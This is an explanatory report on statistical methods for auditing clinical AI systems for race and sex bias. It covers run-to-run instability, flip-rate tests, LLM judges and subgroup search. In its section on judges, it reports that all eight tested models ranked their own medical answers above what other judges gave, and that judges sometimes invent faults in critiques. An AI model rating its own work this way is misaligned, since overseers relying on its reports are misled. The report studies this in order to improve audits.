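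In the two audits that changed the patient's race, a "Black" label did not reduce care. Omar and colleagues found more urgent and more invasive recommendations for Black patients, and the few differences in the pain audit were also toward more treatment. Among human clinicians, researchers have instead documented undertreatment of Black patients' pain. Omar and colleagues found effects of the label in all nine models, while the pain audit found almost none. Young and Matthews cite a third study, by Jarrett and colleagues, in which race caused no harmful change in emergency priority, but homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history did.

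*EQUITRIAGE* found a clear bias against women in two of five models, while the pain audit found no consistent difference between women and men. The two audits, both by Young and Matthews, used different models, and none of the six pain cases they wrote themselves was about chest pain, where the triage bias was strongest. Mount Sinai's account of the Omar study does not compare women with men.

The two audits also differ in how small a bias they could detect. *EQUITRIAGE* had 9,346 pairs for each model, and its strongest finding was a net difference of 4.4 points. The pain audit had 50 clinician-written cases and could not rule out a difference of 5 points in 68 of its 238 comparisons of opioid offers. About half of the configurations also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered anyone else more. The pain audit is good evidence against a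 sizable bias in pain ratings, but it could have missed a bias in opioid decisions as large as DeepSeek's in triage.

### Whether changing a word changes a patient's race

Some scholars object to the idea of a race swap. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann set out the argument in 2019, and the philosopher Lily Hu has since developed it, partly in joint work with Kohler-Hausmann. They argue that race is a social position, and that being Black in the United States partly consists in how neighborhoods, schools, employers and hospitals treat a person. Those experiences also shape the medical record. On their view, an experimenter can't detach race from a person and leave everything else as it was, as a counterfactual pair assumes.

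Suppose an auditor takes the record of a Black woman with untreated high blood pressure, no regular doctor and three earlier emergency visits, and changes "Black" to "White". This changes more than her race, because her history may be less common among White women and a reader might draw different conclusions from it. If the auditor also changed her history to one more typical of a White patient, the two records would no longer describe the same illness. There seems to be no neutral way to decide what should stay the same. Treating her lack of a regular doctor as a medical fact, rather than as part of how race affects her life, is a judgment about what counts as discrimination.

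The audits offer some support for this view. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. "Black" and "Jamal" should have similar effects if both change only the patient's race, but a name can also suggest age, class and region.

The usual reply is to make a narrower claim, that the test measures how sensitive the system is to one word in the patient's description. A language model receives only that description, so the auditor can change the word and leave the rest alone. Like the résumé experiment, this doesn't require a theory of what race is.

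I find no reason in the objection to reject this narrower claim, and it is enough for several purposes.

If a hospital learns that its system rates the same chest pain as less urgent when the patient's name and sex are changed to a woman's, it can ask the vendor for a clinical reason and, if there is none, refuse to use the system for chest pain. In American legal terms, such a result is direct evidence that the patient's description affected the decision, although it doesn't show a discriminatory purpose. The hospital can repeat the test after each update to see whether the bias is gone.

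The narrower claim is not enough to estimate how much better a Black patient would have fared as a White one, or how much of the gap between real groups comes from race. The objection also weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Even if changing "Black" to "White" makes no difference, the system may give worse care to patients who have no regular doctor or live in a poor neighborhood, and those patients may more often be Black.

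## Telling bias apart from the system's own randomness

In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped its decision almost as often on identical cases as on pairs with a different sex and name. An auditor therefore can't interpret a flip rate without knowing the instability floor, which is how often the system changes its decision when the identical case is run again.

### Why identical cases get different answers

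A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random. If "admit" has a probability of 70% and "discharge" 30%, repeated runs will produce both. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer never changes.

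In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests in one batch, and that the order of addition depends on the batch's size. A model can therefore give a different answer about the same patient when the server is busier. The lab gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the change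 increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, because a tiny rounding difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the rest of it.

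*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline cases are therefore the least stable. Bias is also most likely to show in them, so an auditor can't avoid the noise by choosing only easy cases.

### How often a clinical agent changes its decision

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this randomness with FairMedAgent, the test harness that takes an agent through an emergency visit. They ran a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases, ranging from clear to borderline, without changing the patient's description. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions in each run and compared each decision between every pair of runs of the same case. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 16 cases and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The decision differed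 in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

| Decision | Pairs of identical runs that differed |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Give any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The researchers gave the model no criteria for the last decision, so part of that 17.9% may come from a vague question. With only 16 cases, the other figures are rough too. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result in all ten runs, so the instability came from the other 21.

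Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't guess a system's floor from its size. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may explain some of the range.

A model's overall recommendation rate can stay stable while its decisions for individual patients vary at random. For example, it can recommend a scan for 40% of patients on every run but choose different patients each time. Omar and colleagues reran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between the repeats, but that doesn't rule out this kind of variation.

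The floor should be the share of pairs of identical runs that differ, not the share of cases in which the decision ever changed, which grows with the number of runs. If a model orders a test in 10% of runs, 18% of pairs will differ however many runs there are, but the chance of seeing at least one change rises from 41% in five runs to 65% in ten. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for agents that file orders in a hospital record system. One small model ordered something in 43 tasks. Its orders changed at least once across five identical runs in all 43, while 78% of the pairs of runs differed. In 28 of the tasks, the difference was in the test, dose or recorded value itself.

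### Temperature 0 and majority voting

An auditor can reduce the randomness before testing for bias by setting the temperature to 0, but this doesn't always remove it. The floor fell to zero for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on a company's server still changed its decision in 2.3% of pairs.

If the hospital's software samples at random, however, an audit at temperature 0 tests a different system. When a decision depends on one token and changing the patient's description raises the chance of admission from 45% to 55%, the decision at temperature 0 flips every time, which exaggerates the bias. If the change raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the decision at temperature 0 never flips, although in real use four times as many patients would be admitted.

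Majority voting has a similar problem. Taking the most common decision from five runs cut the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting quickly stabilizes decisions that already lean strongly one way, but it doesn't help with those split evenly. It can also hide bias. If one group gets a treatment in 10% of runs and another in 20%, voting over five runs turns those rates into about 1% and 6%. These voted rates are correct only for a hospital that also uses the vote in practice.

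### What bias adds to a flip rate

Suppose a system chooses an action with probability p for one description of a patient and q for the other. A flip occurs if it acts on the first and not the second, or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When the first description is run twice, the two decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor. The floor for the second is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (q − p)². Therefore:

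expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Suppose the system recommends a treatment with probability 0.30 for one version of a case and 0.40 for the other. Two runs of the same version would disagree at a rate of 0.42 for the first and 0.48 for the second, so the average floor is 0.45. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 0.46. A difference of 10 percentage points in how often patients get the treatment therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness.

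This is probably why DeepSeek's two flip rates were so close. If triage were a yes-or-no decision and the bias were the same in every case, a net difference of 4.4 points would add only about 0.2 points to the flip rate. A fixed limit on flip rates, such as the 5% threshold in *EQUITRIAGE*, has the same weakness. An unbiased system would fail if randomness alone flipped 9% of its decisions, while a system with a 4% flip rate would pass even if every flip went against women.

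Measuring the floor for only one description can mislead further. In the example, an auditor who reran only the second description would find a floor of 48%, above the 46% flip rate, even though the system is biased. FairMedAgent's published floors cover only one description, and Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from them.

The comparison also fails if the two rates come from different kinds of runs. Some software lets the auditor set a seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Using the same seed for both versions of a case makes their random draws more alike and reduces accidental flips. In one test by Young and Matthews, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of same-seed pairs when the patient's race or sex changed. Its floor, measured with different seeds, was 17.9%. Comparing those figures would make the model look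 more consistent when the patient changed. When both measurements used different seeds, the flip rate was 19.3%, compared with the floor of 17.9%.

### Counting flips in each direction

Bias is much easier to see in the direction of the flips. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, 500 pairs would divide roughly like this:

| | Treated under second description | Not treated under second description |
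|---|---|---|
| Treated under first description | 60 | 90 |
| Not treated under first description | 140 | 210 |

McNemar's test, a signed test for paired decisions, excludes the 270 pairs in which the decisions match. If the description made no difference, each of the 230 flips would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the expected split would be 115 to 115. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 90 to 140 only about 0.1% of the time. The test requires only one run of each version and no estimate of the floor.

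A test that uses the direction of the flips needs about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5% significance level. A test that uses only the flip rate would need more than 19,000 pairs to tell a rate of 46% from a floor of 45%, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

A small audit can still miss the bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which the description raised the chance of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, starting from rates they had observed in their main model. The signed test almost never detected the bias with 16 cases. It did so in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

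### When opposite biases cancel

The signed test detects only a net difference, so it can miss biases that run in opposite directions. Suppose 250 of the pairs are about chest pain, and describing the patient as a woman instead of a man lowers the chance of a scan from 40% to 30%. In the other 250, which are about abdominal pain, the same change raises the chance from 30% to 40%. About 70 flips favor the man and 45 the woman in the chest-pain cases, and the numbers are reversed in the abdominal cases. The total is about 115 each way, so the test finds no net difference.

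When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated opposite shifts of 10 points, the test rejected fairness in only about 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. Testing each complaint separately helps, since chance would produce a split of 45 to 70 only about one time in 40. But the auditor must choose the groups of cases in advance, because almost any set of results can be divided afterwards so that some group looks biased.

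If the opposite effects follow no pattern the auditor thought of, the remaining option is to run both versions of each case many times. Detecting a 10-point shift in a single case takes about 350 runs of each version. The auditor can also pool, across cases, the amount by which the flip rate exceeds the average floor. This excess is the square of the shift, so opposite effects cannot cancel, but in this example it is only one point.

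### Enough cases, and too many comparisons

Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of cases, because they show only how the system handles the cases already chosen. Young and Matthews therefore average the difference between two descriptions within each case and apply a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each case's difference many times to see how often the average is as large as the real one. Even if all six of the cases they made themselves differed in the same direction, random reversals would match that result 2 times in 64, or 3%. After correction for comparing seven groups with White men, no result from those cases could have been significant.

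As a rough planning target, Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest using enough cases to expect 25 flips. That takes about 289 cases at a floor of 8.7%, but at least 1,000 for the two most stable decisions. An earlier estimate of the floor, based on only four cases, would have put the number at 184. An audit that reaches 25 flips may still be too small to detect a bias of a given size, so the number of cases needed for that has to be calculated separately.

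Testing many groups and decisions creates false alarms. An audit that compares seven groups on six decisions makes 42 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two will look significant even if there is no bias. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared language models' test scores under different personas and found 5 of 720 comparisons significant before this correction and 2 after it. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. False-discovery-rate methods instead limit the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits a broad search. In the pain audit, 25 comparisons fell below the 5% level before such a correction and none after it.

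Comparisons that share a reference group also tend to shift together. If the answers for White men happen to be low, all seven other groups will look high, so seven differences in the same direction are not seven separate pieces of evidence. Comparing the highest and lowest of several groups can also suggest bias where there is none. *AgentFairBench* (2026) shows that with six groups and no bias, this gap will be about 2.25 times the typical difference between two identical runs. The right comparison is the gap between the highest and lowest of six identical runs.

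### A procedure for auditors

The steps below extend a four-step procedure from Bellibatlu and colleagues.

1. **Plan.** Before the first run, list the decisions, attributes and groups of cases to test, and state the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Use that difference to set the number of cases.
2. **Run.** Use the hospital's own settings. Run every description of every case several times, in random order, so that a change in the server doesn't affect one group more than another. Ten repeats of 16 cases took 800 model calls for each description. With a limited budget, add cases before adding repeats.
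3. **Check the prompts.** Confirm that they differ only in the description. In FairMedAgent's pilot, the model declined a prescribing request for the reference patient, and the researchers resent it with extra wording. This spoiled every comparison of prescribing decisions with that patient.
4. **Add controls.** Include identical reruns and an irrelevant detail, such as eye color. In the pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which might have looked like bias if the identical rerun had not changed 5. Also check that the audit can detect a bias known to be there. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias across languages, did this by adding a sentence to the prompts asserting that stereotypes are true.
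5. **Report each decision separately.** Give the flip rate, the floor for both descriptions, the number of flips in each direction and the result of a signed test. With repeated runs, average them within each case first.
6. **Correct for every comparison made,** including those that found nothing, and say how many there were.
7. **Treat "no difference" as a claim that needs evidence.** Report the range of differences that the data can't rule out, and claim equal treatment only if the whole range is smaller than the difference chosen in step 1. A range from 2 points against women to 3 points in their favor would meet a 5-point limit, but a range from 8 against to 12 in favor would leave the question open.
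8. **Repeat the audit,** including the floor, whenever the model, its settings or the service that runs it may have changed.

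## Asking a language model to judge whether an answer is biased

Counting flipped decisions works when a system chooses between fixed options, such as admission and discharge. But much clinical advice is free text, and its wording or omissions can differ between patients even when every recorded decision is the same. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), testers gave ChatGPT requests that differed only in the patient's race, sex or name. ChatGPT included pain management in its plan for a White patient after a fall but omitted it for a Black patient. Its counseling advice stressed empathy for White patients, but for Black patients it stressed documentation in case of legal trouble.

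Some checks don't require a judgment about bias. For example, a model can record whether each plan includes pain relief without seeing the patient's race, and the auditor can then count flips as before. When there are too many answers for people to read, an auditor needs an LLM judge to assess tone and to find stereotypes and omissions that nobody thought to list.

### From rubric to verdict

The auditor starts with a rubric that defines bias. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed one for human raters, along with EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 medical questions designed to provoke biased answers. Their rubric covers six faults:

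- information that is wrong for some groups
- advice that ignores some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- silence about social causes of unequal health
- failure to correct a prejudiced question
- anything likely to deny a group care or information

Raters can apply it to a single answer, to two systems' answers to the same question, or to the two answers from a counterfactual pair.

The judge then reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict. In some designs, it also critiques the answer and gives a second verdict after considering the critique. Finally, the auditor compares the verdicts with labels from human experts.

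Ansari, Fanous and colleagues tested this procedure at Stanford in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases* (Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, 2026). They used 1,146 of the answers that Chang and colleagues had collected at an event where 80 clinicians, engineers and students wrote realistic prompts meant to expose ChatGPT's faults. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access had each produced 382 of them. Two medical students had reviewed each answer, with a third settling disagreements, and these reviewers had labeled 72 of the 1,146 biased.

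GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 served as judges, each with five prompting styles. One was just a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was biased. The others added an instruction to think step by step ("chain of thought"), a longer version of that instruction ("thread of thought"), an instruction to act as a medical professional, or a request to first restate the question in more general terms.

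The judges had a harder task than the reviewers for two reasons. The reviewers had a definition of bias (content that perpetuates discrimination or false stereotypes), but the basic prompt did not give the judges one. The reviewers could also compare answers. For example, they labeled as biased a medical note in which ChatGPT invented a job as a computer programmer for a Chinese patient. In response to similar requests, ChatGPT had given a White patient a supportive family and a Black patient a divorce and strained relationships. A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot make this comparison, so an auditor who has counterfactual pairs should show the judge both answers.

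### Why most flags were wrong

The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers after the critique step. The figures combine all five prompting styles.

| Judge | Biased answers it flagged (sensitivity) | Unbiased answers it passed (specificity) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 89% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 45% | 85% | 13% |
| o1-mini | 34% | 93% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 90% | 13% |

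GPT-4o was the best of the four, but more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong because biased answers were rare. The reviewers had labeled 20 of GPT-4's 382 answers biased and the other 362 unbiased. With a sensitivity of 58%, GPT-4o flagged about 12 of the 20 biased answers. With a specificity of just over 89%, it also flagged 38 or 39 of the unbiased ones, so only about 12 of its roughly 50 flags were right.

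Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. GPT-4o judged about 88% of the answers correctly, but a program that called every answer unbiased would have judged 95% correctly.

The judge could still save reviewers time. Someone who reads the 50 flagged answers will find about 12 biased ones, compared with two or three in 50 answers picked at random. But the judge missed eight other biased answers, and the share of answers it flags is a poor estimate of how common bias is. GPT-4o flagged 13% of the answers, while the reviewers labelled 5% as biased.

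The judge's precision would probably be lower in a hospital, because biased answers would be rarer there than in a test whose prompts were written to provoke bad answers. If 1% of a hospital's answers were biased, only about one in 20 of the same judge's flags would be correct. At that rate of bias, a judge that caught 90% of the biased answers could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the others if half its flags were to be correct.

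All four judges date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well models available in late 2026 would perform. The arithmetic applies to any judge, however, and a newer one would need a very low false-alarm rate to avoid the same result.

The study's headline claim is that the smaller o1-mini achieved up to 53% higher precision than GPT-4o, which is a relative difference. On the answers from GPT-4 with internet access, o1-mini's precision was 36.8% and GPT-4o's was 24.1%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Almost two-thirds of o1-mini's flags were still wrong. Ansari and colleagues also report no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo when each judged answers from its own model family (p = 0.597). That test compared right flags with wrong ones and left out the biased answers that the models missed. GPT-4o found 58% of the biased answers it was given, while GPT-3.5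 Turbo found 23%.

### One phrase and a perfect score

The study's thread-of-thought prompt asked the judge to "walk me through this context in manageable parts step by step", summarizing and analyzing along the way. With this prompt, GPT-4o found 100% of the biased answers and correctly passed 99% of the unbiased ones. It found only 65% of the biased answers with the chain-of-thought prompt, which also asked it to think step by step. Of the answers GPT-4o flagged, 87% were biased with the thread-of-thought prompt, compared with 16% to 21% with the other four prompt styles. The other judges also improved with thread-of-thought, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo found 96% of the biased answers.

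Ansari and colleagues suggest that splitting a long text into parts keeps the judge from missing details. That might explain a modest improvement, but not how a judge reading one answer at a time matched labels based partly on comparisons between answers. With 99% specificity, the judge can't have reached 100% sensitivity by flagging almost everything. Chance is also a poor explanation, because a judge that found all 72 biased answers very likely has a true sensitivity of at least 95%.

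An error in the experiment seems more likely. The program might have included the reviewers' labels or comments in these prompts, or misclassified the long replies when it reduced them to yes or no. Nothing in the paper shows that either happened. If the judges had instead memorized the dataset during training, they should have done well under the other prompting styles too.

Before relying on the phrase, an auditor would want to read the full prompts and replies. A second team should then repeat the test with the labels stored separately, several rewordings of the phrase, and new answers that experts label after the prompt is finalized. The auditor could also take answers the judge classifies as biased, remove only the biased passage, and check whether the verdict changes.

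### Favoring its own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Stanford department, shows one danger of a hospital using the same model to write advice and check it. Eight recent models from four companies each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

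A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To allow for this, the researchers held the answer fixed and compared judges:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Since rank 1 is the best, a positive number means that the model favored its own work. All eight models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not prevent this bias. Removing the rubric made almost no difference.

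The choice of measure can hide a model's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

The study measured general quality rather than bias, and the researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' views. A model might sometimes correctly identify a strength in its own answer that the others missed, but all eight are unlikely to have been right about their own answers. A model that overrates the quality of its own answers may also overlook bias in them.

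*The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example involving patient groups. GPT-4o wrote explanations of diagnoses for different patients, and four members of the research team rated the explanations for empathy. They found less emotional warmth in those for African women than in those for European women. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 rated the explanations, neither model's ratings differed significantly between the two groups. GPT-4o also rated its own explanations higher than the human raters did, while Claude's ratings were close to theirs. The difference the human raters found might be due to chance, because there were only four raters and the p-value was 0.029 among several comparisons. Even so, an auditor should test whether a model misses differences that human raters find.

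### When the judge has the same blind spot

Using a different model as judge reduces self-preference but may leave a more serious problem. If the judge and the audited system learned the same medical myth, the judge will pass answers that repeat it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, call this "shared ignorance" and point out that high agreement between models cannot reveal it. In 27 of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, every LLM judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Only one study tested whether the judge was fair across demographic groups.

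A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements then gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored these shared errors.

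Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong correlations among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that ordinary LLM judges also made nearly all of its confident errors.

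A panel should therefore include models from several developers, but the auditor also needs cases whose correct verdicts were established without the models. For medical myths, these could be answers containing claims that research has disproved. The same applies when an AI agent uses a judge to confirm the biases it reports.

### Names, dialect and typing errors

The judge may also be biased. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that models labeled the same content as less professional, less educated, angrier and more toxic when it was written in African American English instead of standard American English. Names that suggest race or ethnicity also shifted the labels. If a judge reads a patient's message along with the system's reply, such cues could change its verdict on the reply. The usual check, comparing the judge with human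 labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal this, because a judge could agree with people 90% of the time overall and still make most of its errors on one group's messages.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors to texts and asked language models whether each text supported a stereotype. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as they changed the other way, especially for religion, disability, social class and sexual orientation. Clinical notes often contain abbreviations and misspellings, so an audit that quotes them could report bias that isn't there.

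An auditor can test the judge with counterfactual pairs, which change the patient's name, dialect or spelling but keep the system's reply the same. If the reply suits both patients equally well, the judge should give both the same verdict. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the judge is rerun on identical text, the patient's description is affecting it. This test works better for faults such as a missing warning than for stereotypes, because whether a sentence is a stereotype can depend on whom it describes.

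The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader of medical students' work that marked leniently until it was told to be stricter. The review also reports that judges sometimes hallucinate in their evaluations. This is a particular risk when the auditor asks for a critique, because a model asked to find fault may invent one. Auditors should therefore record the judge's verdicts before and after the critique and compare both with the human labels.

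### Human raters disagree too

The tests above treat human labels as correct. Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings of answers that came mostly from Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, and found that reported bias depended on the rater. On one set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group, with younger people reporting more bias than older people, and Black participants more than White participants. On the EquityMedQA questions, however, physicians and equity experts reported similar rates, 14.1% and 12.6%.

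Experts can also miss clear errors. One Med-PaLM 2 answer repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney-function calculators with the outdated race term.

The rule for combining ratings strongly affects how many answers are labeled biased. Suppose three raters each flag 10% of answers, independently of one another. About 27% of answers are labeled biased if one flag is enough, but only about 3% if two are required. A judge's measured precision could therefore change greatly with the rule, even though its verdicts would be the same.

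Some of GPT-4o's false alarms in the Stanford study may therefore have been biased answers that the reviewers missed. If ten of the 38 or 39 false alarms were biased answers, its precision would be about 44% instead of 23%. An auditor can check for this by giving new reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged answers without telling them which ones were flagged.

Disagreement among clinicians also limits how well a judge can do. Li and colleagues cite MedHELM, a medical benchmark in which a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is reasonable for a judge of general quality, but it leaves a lot of room for error. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats as an open question whether a judge can match clinicians' assessments of how complete an answer is.

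### Calibrating a judge and reporting its error

If an auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula from disease screening can correct the share of answers it flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

true share biased = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT-4o flagged 13.1% of GPT-4's answers, with a sensitivity of 58.1% and a specificity of 89.4%. The formula puts the share of biased answers at (0.131 + 0.894 − 1) / (0.581 + 0.894 − 1), or about 5%, which necessarily matches the reviewers' labels because the error rates came from those same answers. In a real audit, people label one set of answers to measure the judge's error rates, and the auditor applies the formula to a much larger set that nobody has labeled. The formula still works if the two sets contain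 different shares of biased answers, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

The corrected figure can be very uncertain. Suppose the judge flags 13.1% of 10,000 new answers, and the auditor measured the judge's error rates on the 20 biased and 362 unbiased answers from the Stanford study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 12% for the true share of biased answers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labeling more unbiased answers would narrow the interval most, while having the judge read more new answers would barely narrow it.

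An audit that compares groups must also measure the judge's errors separately for each group. In an invented example, 5% of the answers are biased in each group, but the judge raises more false alarms about the answers for Black patients than about those for White patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are biased | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
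| Judge's specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Answers flagged | 7.75% | 17.25% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 90% | below zero, so 0% | 14.5% |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 5% | 5% |

The raw flags show a 9.5-point gap between the groups when there is no true gap, and correcting both groups with the average specificity widens it to 14.5 points. Using one set of error rates for several systems can distort comparisons between them in the same way, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against this unless it is justified.

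The audit report should give the judge's exact version and prompt, the rubric, and the number of labeled answers in each group. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and both the raw and the corrected results. The auditor needs to choose the prompt using one set of labeled answers and measure the judge's errors on another, because the best of 20 combinations of judge and prompt will look better than it is on the answers used to choose it. Any change to the judge, the prompt or the audited system requires a new calibration. People should read the flagged answers before anyone acts on them, and should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed. In the Stanford example, about one in 40 passed answers was biased, so a sample of 100 would contain two or three biased answers.

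The formula assumes that the human raters agree or have a way to settle their differences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that when raters disagree, a judge that matches their average may match none of them. The auditor can repeat the calibration separately with each group's labels. If a system passes under the physicians' labels but fails under the equity experts' labels, the hospital needs both results and the answers on which the two groups disagreed.

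## Sending an AI agent to find biases nobody named

The audits described so far test for biases that somebody chose in advance. Young and Matthews decided to change the patient's sex, and an LLM judge checks for the faults listed in its rubric. A system could pass such tests and still give worse advice to patients who write informally, come from a nursing home, or have two particular illnesses at once. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, therefore calls for auditors to also look for unequal performance in groups they didn't specify beforehand.

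With 91 facts recorded about each patient, auditors can define more than 34,000 groups using just one or two facts at a time. That is too many to test by hand, so auditors have automated the search. Some programs search hospital records for patients whom a system serves badly. Others have a language model propose factors that might influence the system's decisions and then test them, or use an agent that adapts each question to the system's previous answers.

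### Searching records for poorly served patients

FairLens, the early tool by Panigutti and colleagues, ranks patient groups by how much a model's predicted diagnoses differ from the recorded ones. The user first picks attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, and the program groups patients by every combination of them.

The top-ranked group, young Black men on Medicaid, had only 16 members, and chance produces the most extreme results in small groups. If a model is wrong about 10% of patients whatever their background, and an auditor divides the patients into 432 groups of 16, about seven groups will have an error rate of 31% or more by luck alone. The program's explanation of the errors in this group also looks doubtful. One of the three history items it linked to the excess of predicted mood disorders was a code for giving birth, which is an implausible source of errors about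 young men. FairLens also treats the recorded diagnosis as correct. If doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia too readily in these men, a model that correctly predicted it less often would appear less accurate.

Newer methods search more attributes and test what they find. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) used 60,998 admissions to five hospitals to examine a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Its program, AFISP, first finds the patients for whom the model performs worst. It then writes short rules describing them, using up to three of 91 recorded facts, and keeps the rules that pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. The model scored 0.986 out of 1 overall (guessing would score 0.5), but 0.81 among the 562 patients who had both anemia and a lung disease.

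AFISP reported 13 such groups. Nine of them combined several facts, so an auditor checking one fact at a time would have missed them. A search of every group defined by one or two facts found 748 with poor results, more than a hospital could investigate.

These findings concern performance and are only indirectly related to bias. None of the 13 groups was defined by age or sex, and race was not among the 91 facts. A model may also score lower in a group of very sick patients only because they resemble one another more, which makes the task harder. One way to check is to try to close the gap. When Subbaswamy and colleagues added training cases from the group with anemia and lung disease, the model improved for that group and for patients overall, so at least part of the gap was avoidable. The results also depend on how the auditor measures performance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven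 Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) found that different measures led to different groups for the same clinical risk models.

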